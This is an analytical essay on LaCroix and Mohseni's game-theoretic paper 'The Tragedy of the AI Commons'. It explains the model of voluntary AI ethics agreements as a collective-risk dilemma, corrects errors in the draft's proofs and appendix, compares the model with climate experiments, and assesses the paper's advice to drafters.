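# LaCroix and Mohseni's "The Tragedy of the AI Commons": AI ethics agreements as a collective-risk dilemma

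## Describing an ethics agreement as a game

Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* is a philosophy paper about when artificial intelligence researchers and institutions will follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviour spreads through a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. In the paper's model, members who follow the guidelines give something up, and if too few members of a group follow them, everyone in the group risks a loss.

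LaCroix and Mohseni posted the paper on arXiv in 2020 and revised it in January 2021. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the final version in 2022, as article 289 of volume 200, and LaCroix's *Research* page lists that version as the one to cite. Both earned their doctorates in the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine, according to LaCroix's *Curriculum Vitae* and *Aydin Mohseni*, a profile at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science. When they revised the paper, LaCroix held postdoctoral posts in Toronto and at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal, so he was working among the kind of people the guidelines address. He now teaches at Durham University, and Mohseni teaches at Carnegie Mellon University.

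### Guidelines that nobody enforces

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from universities, professional societies, intergovernmental bodies and others, including one federation of trade unions. The AI Ethics Lab in Boston later counted 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, a figure that appears in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Of the 84 documents in the earlier collection, 73 mentioned transparency and 68 mentioned fairness, but no principle appeared in all of them, and drafters who used the same word often meant different things by it. The model simplifies this variety to one proposed norm, which an actor either follows or doesn't.

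The documents may not have changed anyone's conduct. LaCroix and Mohseni cite an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios based largely on real dilemmas, such as whether to download work data to a personal drive to finish a job at home. About half the participants saw the ACM code and learned that their fictional employer had built its culture on it. The others learned only that the employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario.

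Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, summed this up by calling the effectiveness of such codes "almost zero", which overstates the evidence. The sample was small. On one scenario about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two options, compared with 28 of the 56 who did not see it, and even this difference was not statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did, and they point out that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices when a code was present. The control group was also told that ethics mattered, so the experiment compares a code with a general appeal to good standards. The study is still decent evidence that giving developers a code alone makes no large difference.

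Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, a term for declarations, codes and guidelines that are not legally binding. LaCroix and Mohseni also call them "non-legislative policy instruments". They take the legal background from *Hard Choices and Soft Law*, a 2003 article in which Lorne Sossin and Charles Smith examined the written and unwritten instruments that shape decisions inside government. Sossin and Smith complained that soft law steers officials while shielding them from the scrutiny that comes with hard law. Soft law has less force in AI ethics. Hagendorff, who compared 21 major guidelines, could name only two penalties, reputational damage and exclusion from professional bodies, and he judged both rather feeble. He also suspected that some companies liked guidelines because a published set of principles might persuade legislators that no law was needed.

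His own remedy was virtue ethics, which focuses on a person's character rather than on rules. He thought developers should develop dispositions that lead them to act well, including the courage to refuse some kinds of work. LaCroix and Mohseni answer that this remedy has the same problem as the guidelines. "Be virtuous" is also a norm that nobody enforces, so a developer who had reason to ignore the guidelines has the same reason to ignore it.

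The reply works against instructing people to be virtuous, but less well against training them to be, because successful training changes what they want. Someone who dislikes shipping a biased product gives up less overall by following a rule against it. Hagendorff had also proposed adding to the rules rather than replacing them, and in his follow-up, *AI virtues* (2020), he added measures that organisations could take to support ethical decisions. Still, LaCroix and Mohseni are right that improving the wording of a norm, or adding a norm about norms, doesn't change the incentives, which are what they set out to model.

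### From two players to a threshold

A social dilemma is a situation in which each actor does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none does. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI labs are each deciding whether to pay for an outside audit of their systems. Each audit costs the lab that commissions it 3 units and raises public trust in the field, which is worth 2 units to each lab. If both labs commission audits, each gets 4 − 3 = 1. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one does, that lab gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other gets 2. Whatever the other lab does, a lab is 1 unit better off skipping the audit. So both skip it and get 0, although each would get 1 if both commissioned audits.

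An actor who follows the proposed norm, and gives up some payoff to do so, is a cooperator; one who does not is a defector. With many players, the same structure is called a "tragedy of the commons", which gives the paper its title. David Poole and Alan Mackworth give an example with 100 people in section *14.8 Social Impact* of their online textbook on artificial intelligence. Driving is worth 10 units to the driver and does 100 units of damage, which everybody shares equally, while walking is worth 1 and does no damage. A driver bears only 1 unit of the harm from her own car, so she nets 9 by driving and 1 by walking. If all 100 people therefore drive, each ends up with 10 − 100 = −90.

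In both examples, a contribution does the same amount of good however many other people contribute. A collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, is a social dilemma in which a group risks a shared loss unless enough of its members contribute. A single contribution therefore matters only when the group would otherwise be exactly one short of the threshold. The members are also protecting something they already have, and they may keep it even if they fall short.

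Suppose each of the two labs starts with 100 units, complying uses 10, and each lab expects to lose 50 unless both comply. If the other lab complies, complying leaves a lab with 90 and defecting leaves it with 50. If the other lab defects, complying leaves it with 40 and defecting with 50. Defecting is no longer always the better choice, because the better choice now depends on what a lab expects the other to do. Mutual compliance and mutual defection can therefore each sustain themselves once established.

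### The payoffs

In the January 2021 draft, LaCroix and Mohseni randomly divide a population of Z actors into groups of N, and each group plays the game separately. Every actor starts with an endowment b, which represents what it has to lose. Cooperators give up a fraction c of their endowment, and defectors give up nothing. A group avoids the loss if it has at least n* cooperators. LaCroix and Mohseni usually express this threshold as a fraction of the group, p*, so n* is p* times N, rounded up to a whole number. If the group falls short, harm follows with probability r and destroys a fraction m of each member's endowment. Both r and m are perceived quantities, so actors respond to how likely and how bad they believe the harm to be, whether or not they are right.

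Write j for the number of cooperators in a group, and let Θ(x) be a switch that equals 0 when x is negative and 1 otherwise. A defector's expected payoff is

π_D(j) = b · Θ(j − n*) + b(1 − rm) · [1 − Θ(j − n*)]

and a cooperator's is the same amount minus the cost of complying:

π_C(j) = π_D(j) − cb

When the group reaches its threshold, the switch is on, and a defector keeps b while a cooperator keeps b(1 − c). When the group falls short, the switch is off, and they can expect b(1 − rm) and b(1 − rm − c). (A reader who checks the technical appendix of the 2021 draft will find the second switch printed without the "1 −" in front of it. That must be a slip, since it would pay successful groups almost double; the proofs in the same draft use the values given here.)

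In an example group of five labs, each lab has 100 units. Compliance costs a tenth of that, so c = 0.1. Half the group must comply, which means three labs after rounding up. The labs believe that failure has a 0.5 probability of causing harm that would destroy 80% of what they have, so the perceived loss rm is 0.4. A defector in a failed group ends up with either 100 or 20, an average of 60.

| Cooperators in the group | Payoff to each cooperator | Payoff to each defector | Total for the group |
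|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 290 |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 280 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 470 |
| 4 | 90 | 100 | 460 |
| 5 | 90 | – | 450 |

Within any mixed group, defectors get 10 units more than cooperators because they enjoy the same outcome without contributing to it. A self-interested lab may still do better by complying, because its choice can change which row the group ends up in. Suppose two of the other four labs comply. The undecided lab gets 60 if it defects and 90 if it complies, because complying brings the group to three. If only one other lab complies, complying would lower the undecided lab's payoff from 60 to 50, and if three others do, from 100 to 90. Complying therefore raises a lab's payoff only when the group needs exactly one more lab to comply, so the prospects of an agreement depend on how often an actor is in that position.

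Santos and Pacheco (2011) devised this game in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* to study cooperation on climate change. They also have a population of Z, groups of N, an endowment b and a cost c, but write M for the threshold. In their version, a group that falls short of the threshold loses everything with probability r. The two games have the same payoffs when m = 1 in the formulas above.

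The added m enters the payoffs only as a product with r, so whatever Santos and Pacheco proved about a risk of 0.4 also holds for any r and m that multiply to 0.4. Keeping the two separate still lets the drafter of a guideline ask whether people underrate the chance of harm or its size. Using the product assumes that an actor is indifferent between an 80% chance of losing half its endowment and a 40% chance of losing all of it, but a real company might see a large difference between a bad year and bankruptcy.

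The formulas also differ slightly from the verbal description. Santos and Pacheco describe the members of a failed group as losing whatever they have left, but the payoff formula calculates the loss on the original endowment, including the part a cooperator has already spent. In the group of five, a cooperator whose group fails should expect 60% of 90, or 54, according to the verbal description, but the formula gives 50. The difference hardly matters when the cost of cooperating is small.

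The game may fit AI ethics less well than it fits climate. Santos and Pacheco could point to environmental treaties that take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so the threshold has a literal meaning. A code of AI ethics usually has no such number. Public trust might hold as long as most labs behave well and collapse somewhere below that, but it would be hard to locate the point. If good conduct by each additional lab reduced harm a little, the situation would be more like the driving example than the table.

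### What the game takes for granted

The formulas don't specify who the players are. LaCroix and Mohseni mostly have researchers and labs in mind, but when they apply the model at the end of the draft, the players are the member states of UNESCO, and cooperating means ratifying a recommendation. The mathematics stays the same, but the result means something different, because ratifying a recommendation doesn't audit any AI systems, and the labs in a country that ratifies it still face their own dilemma.

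In the model, cooperators comply with the agreement. A footnote to the draft separates signing up from following through, which LaCroix and Mohseni left for a companion project on "cheap talk", meaning statements that don't in themselves affect payoffs. LaCroix presented that project as a poster at the Philosophy of Science Association in 2021. The simplification is convenient, but it leaves out the failure to follow through that worried Hagendorff. For example, a group of five with three signatories, one of which does nothing, has only two cooperators and fails.

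All actors also have the same endowment, face the same cost, perceive the same risk and count equally towards the threshold. Santos and Pacheco make the same assumption for most of their paper, then relax part of it by letting some players belong to many more groups than others. In AI research, differences in how much harm each developer could cause may matter more. If the harm would come mainly from the largest developer, the compliance of four small labs does little to prevent it, and counting compliant labs is the wrong way to measure success. In the model, compliance is also all or nothing, and the payoffs include neither fines for defectors nor rewards for cooperators.

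Finally, the model assumes that a group that fails harms only itself, so a neighbouring group that has reached its threshold is unaffected. This is odd even for the climate, which Santos and Pacheco themselves describe as an indivisible good, because under their payoffs a region that meets its own target is safe from everyone else's emissions. For AI, the assumption suits some harms, such as a national scandal that leads one country's labs to lose their public funding. It does not suit a biased hiring system, which harms job applicants who are not players in the game, or an accident that discredits the whole field, including careful labs. The paper's case for small agreements depends heavily on this assumption, since a small group has much less reason to comply if its neighbours' failures can still ruin it.

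## Calculating when compliance pays

Santos and Pacheco calculated how often an actor's group is exactly one cooperator short of its threshold, the only case in which complying benefits the actor. Their result also holds for the AI version, with the perceived loss rm replacing their risk r.

### The pivotal probability

Let x be the share of cooperators in the whole population, and consider one lab whose N − 1 fellow group members are a random draw from it. Complying costs the lab cb, and it saves the lab an expected loss of rm times b if exactly n* − 1 of the others comply. The chance that exactly that many do is the pivotal probability:

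Γ(x) = C(N − 1, n* − 1) · x^(n* − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − n*)

The first factor counts the ways of picking n* − 1 labs out of N − 1. The other two give the probability that all the labs picked comply and all the rest do not. On average, cooperators earn b · [Γ(x) · rm − c] more than defectors, so cooperation spreads when

Γ(x) · rm > c

Compliance pays only when the pivotal probability exceeds c/rm, the cost of complying as a fraction of the perceived loss. The size of the endowment does not affect this condition.

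Suppose that compliance costs a tenth of a lab's endowment and that labs expect to lose half of it if their group fails. Compliance then pays only when the pivotal probability exceeds 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In groups of five that need three cooperators, this probability is 6x²(1 − x)², where x is the share of labs that comply. It is about 0.05 when 10% of labs comply, 0.375 when half do, and about 0.05 again when 90% do. Compliance therefore pays when half of labs comply but not at either extreme, because one more cooperator rarely saves a group when few labs comply and is rarely needed when nearly all do.

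The pivotal probability equals 0.2 at two values of x, 24% and 76%. The lower value is the tipping point. If fewer than 24% of labs comply, cooperation dies out. Between the two values it grows, and above 76% it shrinks back to 76%, which is the stable mix. Santos and Pacheco proved that this pattern holds for any threshold above one and below the full group, as long as c/rm is less than the maximum of Γ, which occurs at x = (n* − 1)/(N − 1). If c/rm exceeds that maximum, cooperation declines from every starting point.

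With the same cost and perceived loss, and half of each group required to comply, group size has a large effect:

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Highest pivotal probability | Tipping point | Stable mix | Groups that reach the threshold at the stable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | none | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.38 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.26 | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | none | none | – |

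In a pair, one cooperator is enough, so a lab in a population of defectors is certain to be pivotal, and cooperation can spread even if no lab cooperates at first. In groups of 20, the pivotal probability never reaches 0.2, and labs end up defecting whatever the starting mix. The last column shows that a stable mix doesn't protect every group, since even when 56% of all labs comply, almost a quarter of the groups of ten have too few complying labs by chance.

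### Imitation and long-run behaviour

Nobody in the model calculates a pivotal probability. Actors copy each other instead, by a procedure called the Fermi process. At each step the model picks two actors at random, a focal individual and a role model, and compares the average payoffs of their two strategies. The focal individual adopts the role model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(π_f − π_r)))

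where π_f and π_r are the payoffs of the focal individual's strategy and the role model's. The number λ, called the intensity of selection, sets how closely actors attend to the difference. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high values they always copy the strategy that pays more.

LaCroix and Mohseni use λ = 5, with an endowment of 1 and a population of Z = 100. In the groups of five above, when half the population complies, cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by 0.375 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.0875. A defector who meets a cooperator then switches with probability 0.61, and a cooperator who meets a defector switches with probability 0.39. Actors therefore often copy behaviour with a lower payoff. A mutation rate of μ = 0.10, representing experiments and mistakes, adds more noise.

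LaCroix and Mohseni calculate the gradient of selection and the stationary distribution to see where this copying leads. The gradient of selection is the chance that the number of cooperators rises by one at the next step, minus the chance that it falls by one. Mutation adds equally to both chances in their formulas, so the gradient is positive exactly when Γ(x) · rm exceeds c. The stationary distribution is the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run. It adds information that the gradient lacks, because a noisy population sometimes moves against the gradient and can cross a tipping point by chance.

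From these two calculations LaCroix and Mohseni distinguish four outcomes:

1. Universal defection is the only stable state.
2. Universal defection and a mix of cooperators and defectors are both stable, but the population spends most of its time near universal defection.
3. The same two states are stable, but the population spends most of its time near the mix.
4. Universal cooperation is the only stable state.

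They count the last two as success.

The groups of five and ten in the table show why the gradient is not enough. Both have a tipping point and a stable mix, but under the paper's settings, a population divided into groups of five spends more than 99% of its time above the tipping point, while one divided into groups of ten spends only about 4%. In groups of ten, a larger share of the population must cooperate before cooperators do better than defectors, and their advantage never exceeds 0.03, which is small enough for a run of bad luck to undo easily.

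Groups of two fit none of the four outcomes, because their only stable state is a mix of cooperators and defectors. Universal cooperation can be the sole stable state only if complying costs nothing or if each group is a single actor who bears the whole loss. Omitting the mixed case matters little in practice. If compliance cost 1% of the endowment instead of 10%, the stable mix in pairs would be 98% cooperators, which is hard to distinguish from universal cooperation.

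Santos and Pacheco had already concluded that chance could move a population past the tipping point, making the tipping point "irrelevant". They simulated 50 actors in groups of six that each needed three cooperators. When the risk was high, the population spent most of its time in states where cooperators prevailed, wherever it started.

This is true in the long run, which can be very long. With groups of five again and no cooperators at the start, the formulas in LaCroix and Mohseni's draft imply that the population needs roughly 20,000 steps on average to first reach its tipping point. One actor reconsiders at each step, so each of the 100 actors reconsiders about 200 times. If labs review their ethics policies once a year, that takes about two centuries. The stationary distribution shows which state is more durable, but drafters can't use it to forecast what voluntary guidelines will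 achieve in the next decade.

### Cost and perceived loss

Most of the draft's figures map which outcome occurs at each combination of two quantities. LaCroix and Mohseni's poster summarising the paper has separate panels for groups of 2, 5, 10 and 20. One map plots the probability of harm against its size, with half the group required to comply and a cost of 0.01. Another plots the product of that probability and size against the cost. Cooperation does better in smaller groups and as the perceived loss rises relative to the cost.

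The condition above explains the shape of these maps. When half the group must comply, a stable mix exists only if compliance costs less than 38% of the perceived loss in groups of five, 26% in groups of ten and 18% in groups of 20. The limit falls more slowly as groups grow, and is still 8% in groups of 100. Large groups can therefore still have a stable mix when compliance costs little. If it cost 1% of the endowment and labs still expected to lose half, groups of 20 would have a tipping point of 25% and a stable mix of 70%.

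LaCroix and Mohseni explain the effect of group size by comparing two extremes. In a group of one, the actor alone decides the outcome, so every cooperator succeeds and every defector fails. In an enormous group, one actor's choice makes almost no difference, and the share of cooperators is nearly the same as in the population. Cooperators and defectors therefore succeed or fail together, but only cooperators bear the cost of cooperating. Between these extremes, a cooperator is more likely than a defector to be in a successful group, because it counts towards its own group's threshold. When the averages are calculated correctly, the difference between their chances of being in a successful group is exactly the pivotal probability.

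### Strict and lenient thresholds

Santos and Pacheco recommend small groups with "stringent requirements". LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is generally more likely to succeed when a smaller fraction of the group has to cooperate. The two games have the same payoff structure, so this looks like a contradiction. Varying the threshold in groups of ten, with the same cost and perceived loss as before, shows where the difference comes from:

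| Cooperators needed out of ten | Tipping point | Stable mix | Groups that reach the threshold at the stable mix | Long-run time above the tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 27% | 79% | over 95% |
| 5 | 33% | 56% | 77% | about 4% |
| 8 | 64% | 89% | 90% | almost none |

A strict threshold raises both the tipping point and the stable mix. If a group needs eight cooperators, a lab remains likely to be pivotal until nearly everyone complies, so a population that gets past the tipping point reaches a high level of cooperation. The tipping point is very hard to reach, though, because almost two thirds of the labs must comply before compliance is the better choice. With a threshold of two, cooperation starts easily but stops spreading at 27%, because most groups have their two cooperators by then.

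Santos and Pacheco were mainly interested in how much cooperation a population can sustain, and they acknowledged that a higher threshold makes cooperation harder to establish. LaCroix and Mohseni care more about whether a population will reach a cooperative state and stay there, which is the more useful question for a norm that hardly anyone follows yet. They note that under a high threshold, a cooperative mix may be stable but still "vanishingly unlikely" to occur.

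Part of the case for strictness also depends on how Santos and Pacheco set up their comparison. In one of their two tests of group size, they kept the threshold at two cooperators and varied the group from four members to 48. Two out of four is a stricter requirement than two out of 48, but the group is also much smaller, so the test can't separate the effect of strictness from that of group size. In the other test, they required half of every group to cooperate, and small groups still did best, though by a smaller margin.

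The effect of group size on the tipping point depends on whether the threshold is a fixed number of cooperators or a fixed fraction of the group. If two cooperators are required, with the costs used above, groups of five have a tipping point of 6% and a stable mix with 55% cooperators, while groups of ten have a tipping point of 3% and a stable mix with 27%. Cooperation starts more easily in larger groups because two cooperators are still enough, but it settles at a lower level. With a fixed fraction, larger groups make cooperation harder to start and also lower the level at which it settles.

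Lower thresholds are not always better either. In groups of ten, a lab's probability of being pivotal peaks at 0.39 when two cooperators are needed, 0.26 when five are and 0.31 when eight are. If complying cost 28% of the perceived loss, a stable mix would exist with a threshold of two or eight but not five. This peak is lowest when the group needs about half its members, because the number of cooperators varies most from group to group when about half the population cooperates. When all ten must comply, the tipping point is 84%, and above it the population moves towards universal cooperation. LaCroix and Mohseni's four outcomes do not include this case, in which universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable.

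### Checking the proofs

In an appendix to the 2021 draft, LaCroix and Mohseni try to show that these patterns don't depend on the numbers they chose. They offer proofs that selection for cooperation weakens as the cost rises, strengthens as the perceived loss rises, and weakens as groups get larger. Their definition requires each effect to hold at every mix of cooperators and defectors. They allow any positive λ and any mutation rate between 0 and 1.

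The results for cost and perceived loss are correct and follow from the condition Γ(x) · rm > c. The result for group size is false as stated. Suppose that 10% of the population complies and half of each group must do so. The pivotal probability is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in groups of three and 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 in groups of four, so enlarging the group makes compliance more worthwhile. Half of three rounds up to two, so both groups need two cooperators, and the larger group has one more member who might cooperate.

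The proof does not account for this because it treats group size, N, as continuous and differentiates only part of the formula. It holds fixed the probabilities of different group compositions and the number of cooperators required, both of which change with N.

The broad trend still holds after the correction. When the group size is even, half the group is a whole number, so no rounding occurs. Going from one even size to the next multiplies the pivotal probability by x(1 − x) and by a number smaller than four. Since x(1 − x) is at most a quarter, the probability always falls. A drafter can assume that groups of 20 are harder than groups of ten, but not that adding one member always makes things harder.

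λ and μ affect the results more than one would expect from the proofs. They don't change the direction of selection, so tipping points and stable mixes stay the same. But they do change how much time the population spends on each side of the tipping point, which distinguishes the second outcome from the third. If λ were close to zero, actors would copy almost at random, and the population in groups of ten would spend more than half its time above its tipping point instead of 4%. Raising the mutation rate far enough has a similar effect. LaCroix and Mohseni would then have to classify the same agreement as a success, even though its costs and benefits had not changed. Santos and Pacheco used the same intensity of selection as LaCroix and Mohseni but a tenth of the mutation rate (0.01), so the long-run shares in the two papers are not directly comparable.

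The appendix to the 2021 draft also has two misprints that would mislead anyone programming the model from it. One is a reversed sign in the transition probabilities, which makes the number of cooperators less likely to rise the better they are doing. The sign is correct in the formula for the gradient of selection further down, and in the transition probabilities in a shorter, conference-format version of the paper.

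The other misprint is in the average payoffs, where the cooperators' weights add up to x instead of 1 and the defectors' weights add up to 1 − x. When 10% of the population complies, the printed formulas would give cooperators a tenth of their true average payoff and defectors nine tenths of theirs. The formulas would therefore favour whichever behaviour was more common, and universal cooperation would be stable even where compliance wasn't worth the money. That contradicts the first of the four outcomes, so the program that produced the figures presumably used the correct averages. Both misprints are in the 2021 draft, and the version in *Synthese* may have corrected them.

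## Turning the results into advice on drafting an agreement

LaCroix and Mohseni end their 2021 draft with five "morals" for people who write ethics agreements. They advise drafters to lower the cost of cooperating, work with small, decentralised groups, let participation be voluntary, assess the risks of non-cooperation accurately, and avoid combining many proposals. The model directly supports the advice on cost and group size, and it explains why perceptions of risk matter. The advice on voluntary participation and on combining proposals comes from separate arguments, though the model's formulas can help test them.

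### Cheaper norms

A free audit template lowers the cost of an audit without reducing the protection it gives. A shorter audit also costs less, but it may protect less. If a norm costs half as much and prevents half as much harm, the cost is still the same fraction of the perceived loss, so compliance is worthwhile no more often than before. The model treats cost and protection as independent, so weakening a norm until it protected nobody would appear to improve its prospects.

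LaCroix and Mohseni add that once an agreement has a critical mass of cooperators, its inertia makes cooperating more attractive. In their model this is true only up to a point, because the probability that a lab's cooperation is pivotal falls again as compliance becomes common. Above the stable mix, labs do better by leaving compliance to others.

### Small groups and shared harm

LaCroix and Mohseni suggest targeting principles at individual labs or professional organisations instead of having one set for everyone. Their results favour small groups, but each group in the model suffers only from its own failure. Some AI harms fall on everyone, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats safety as a good that all countries share. Milinski and Marotzke (2022) raise the same objection to climate models of this type in *Economic experiments support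 Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*.

Suppose that part of a lab's loss is local, meaning that it depends on the lab's own group, and the rest depends on what all labs do. Only the local part can make compliance the better choice, because the rest hits cooperators and defectors equally. In groups of five, with compliance costing a tenth of the endowment, the local part has to exceed 0.1/0.375, or about 27% of the endowment. If labs expect to lose half their endowment, more than about 53% of that loss must therefore be local. If none of it is local, defectors always earn more, and imitation leads to universal defection however large the danger.

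Real people may do better than these imitators. Milinski and Marotzke put 396 German students into groups of nine and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If a group paid in €180 in total, its members kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it. The harm was therefore entirely shared, yet groups came close to the target on average even when they had no other incentive to pay.

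The experiment also compared undivided groups of nine with groups split into three subgroups of three, each subgroup with its own target of €60. In one version, members of a subgroup that reached €60 earned an extra €8 each, even if the whole group failed. Groups offered this reward collected significantly more than undivided groups. The average choices that Milinski and Marotzke report imply totals of roughly €173 for undivided groups, €178 for divided groups without the reward, and €186 for divided groups with it. Most of the improvement seems to have come with the reward. The €5 difference between undivided groups and divided groups without the reward could easily be chance, since each of those two conditions had only ten groups.

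This supports a narrower version of the advice, which is that dividing people into small groups helps most when each group gets some benefit of its own from complying. Some AI norms might provide such a benefit, for example if hospitals in a region bought software only from suppliers that tested it for bias. If the harm is purely global, a drafter can't create that benefit just by making the groups smaller.

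### Choosing partners

The argument for voluntary participation is that cooperators who can choose their partners will tend to choose each other, so their groups will succeed more often and others will copy them. The model doesn't include this choice of partners, because it assigns actors to groups at random. Participation in the model is already voluntary in the ordinary sense, since anyone may defect.

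Adding partner choice to the formulas is simple. Let s be the share of groups whose members are all of the same type, with the rest formed at random. In a uniform group, a cooperator always avoids the loss and a defector never does. Elsewhere, the usual pivotal probability applies. Compliance then pays when

[s + (1 − s) · Γ(x)] · rm > c

With a cost of a tenth and a perceived loss of half, cooperation spreads from any starting point once s exceeds 0.2. This holds even in groups of 20, where random grouping leads everyone to defect. Partner choice can therefore promote cooperation more than shrinking the groups does, provided that cooperators can recognise each other and keep defectors out.

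An open invitation doesn't ensure either. Juvshik argued in Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* in 2023 that voluntary compliance makes free riding possible. His argument is compatible with LaCroix and Mohseni's, because a company that stays outside a club suffers only if the club's benefits are limited to its members. Partner choice also doesn't protect against a harm that reaches every group.

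Some experimental evidence supports starting with willing participants. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a climate game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Free riders ignored the messages, but players already inclined to contribute kept doing so for longer after their group had fallen behind.

### Perceived risk

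The fourth moral follows partly from the model, in which a higher perceived loss makes cooperation easier. Milinski, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, the experiment that introduced the game described above. Each group of six students had a target of €120, and each student started with €40, so a fair share was €20. The experimenters varied only the probability of losing everything if the group missed the target, with ten groups at each level.

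| Probability of loss | Each player's payoff if all pay a fair share | Each player's expected payoff if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Higher risk led to more cooperation, but half the groups still failed when the risk was 90%, although success would have left each player with five times as much as doing nothing. The students also knew the odds exactly, while a lab deciding whether to follow a code has to guess them.

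LaCroix and Mohseni add that "there may be less harm in overstating" the consequences of not cooperating than in understating them. They reason that a group loses more by failing to cooperate when it matters than by cooperating unnecessarily. If compliance costs a tenth of the endowment and the true expected loss is half, needless compliance wastes 10% of the endowment, while a failure that compliance would have prevented loses a net 40%. The comparison reverses when compliance is expensive and the danger is small. If someone had persuaded the students in the 10% condition that the risk was 90%, and they had all paid their fair share, each would have been €16 worse off on average.

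Exaggeration also damages trust. LaCroix and Mohseni note, when discussing promises to comply, that cheap signals can be uninformative or dishonest. A drafter's warning is also a cheap signal. Suppose labs learn that drafters usually double the danger, and start halving whatever they hear. They then take an honest warning of a 50% loss to mean 25%, and a cost of 10% becomes 0.4 of the perceived loss. That is above the limit of 0.375 for groups of five, so cooperation collapses even though the warning was accurate.

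The best defence of LaCroix and Mohseni is that they don't recommend lying. They call for accuracy, and their remark about overstatement can be read as advice for people who are honestly unsure. If experts think the loss could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, a drafter may reasonably plan for the upper end. But she should publish the whole range and explain why she chose caution, because presenting 60% as the best estimate would be dishonest.

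### An unclear threshold

The five morals don't include making the threshold clear, though experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten play a game in which they could prevent a catastrophe by contributing enough. Some groups knew they needed 150 units, while others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Cooperation usually succeeded when players knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Players facing an uncertain threshold also pledged less than they had proposed, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

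A little uncertainty about the threshold may be harmless. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found that cooperation held up when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players didn't know the odds of each possible value. Groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

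These results are a reason not to apply the model too confidently to AI, where hardly anyone could say how many careful labs are enough. In *Evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma*, a review of related climate models, Tavoni (2014) accepted that high perceived risk and small groups can rescue cooperation, but called the result "hostage" to uncertainty about the threshold. A drafter can specify that an agreement takes effect once, say, ten labs have joined. Labs would then know when their obligations begin, but not how many of them must comply to prevent the harm.

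### Bundling proposals

LaCroix and Mohseni argue against bundling norms because an actor can't be more likely to accept a whole package than to accept its least acceptable part. If 90% of labs would accept each of five norms, and their objections are unrelated, only 59% would accept all five. If the same labs object to every norm, the figure stays at 90%. Bundling therefore reduces acceptance more when different labs object to different norms.

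The argument also leaves out bargaining. A government that cares about privacy and another that cares about jobs might each reject the other's proposal if it were offered alone, but accept both together. Offering every norm separately makes such a trade harder.

In the game, bundling norms does no harm if they all have the same ratio of cost to perceived loss, but adding a norm that costs a lot and seems to prevent little does. Suppose that each of five norms costs 2% of a lab's endowment and prevents a perceived loss of 10%. Together they cost 10% and prevent 50%, so the ratio is 0.2 for one norm or all five, and the tipping point in groups of five is 24% either way. Adding a norm that costs another 10% but seems to prevent only another 5% raises the tipping point to 44% and lowers the stable mix from 76% to 56%. In groups of ten, it removes the stable mix. Drafters should therefore worry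 less about the number of norms than about whether each one seems worth its cost to the people who must follow it.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

LaCroix and Mohseni apply their advice to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was then preparing. They ask the reader to imagine serving on its expert drafting group. They see little reason to expect the text to work much better than the 84 documents already circulating. To improve its chances, they suggest starting with a few modest proposals that require little sacrifice, strengthening them later, and consulting the public as well as experts from many fields.

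Small groups are hard to arrange in an organisation with 193 member states. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore propose a common framework whose details each state would fill in, much as Canada divides power between its federal, provincial and local governments. They expect this to create smaller cooperating subgroups. The framework would change who writes the rules, but the model defines a group by who shares a loss. Separate rules would create something like 193 separate games if a country's labs could protect public trust at home by behaving well, but the states would remain one large group if an accident anywhere damaged the whole field. Freedom over the details would also let a state choose the least demanding reading of each principle, which would make the agreement easier to comply with but might also reduce the protection it provides.

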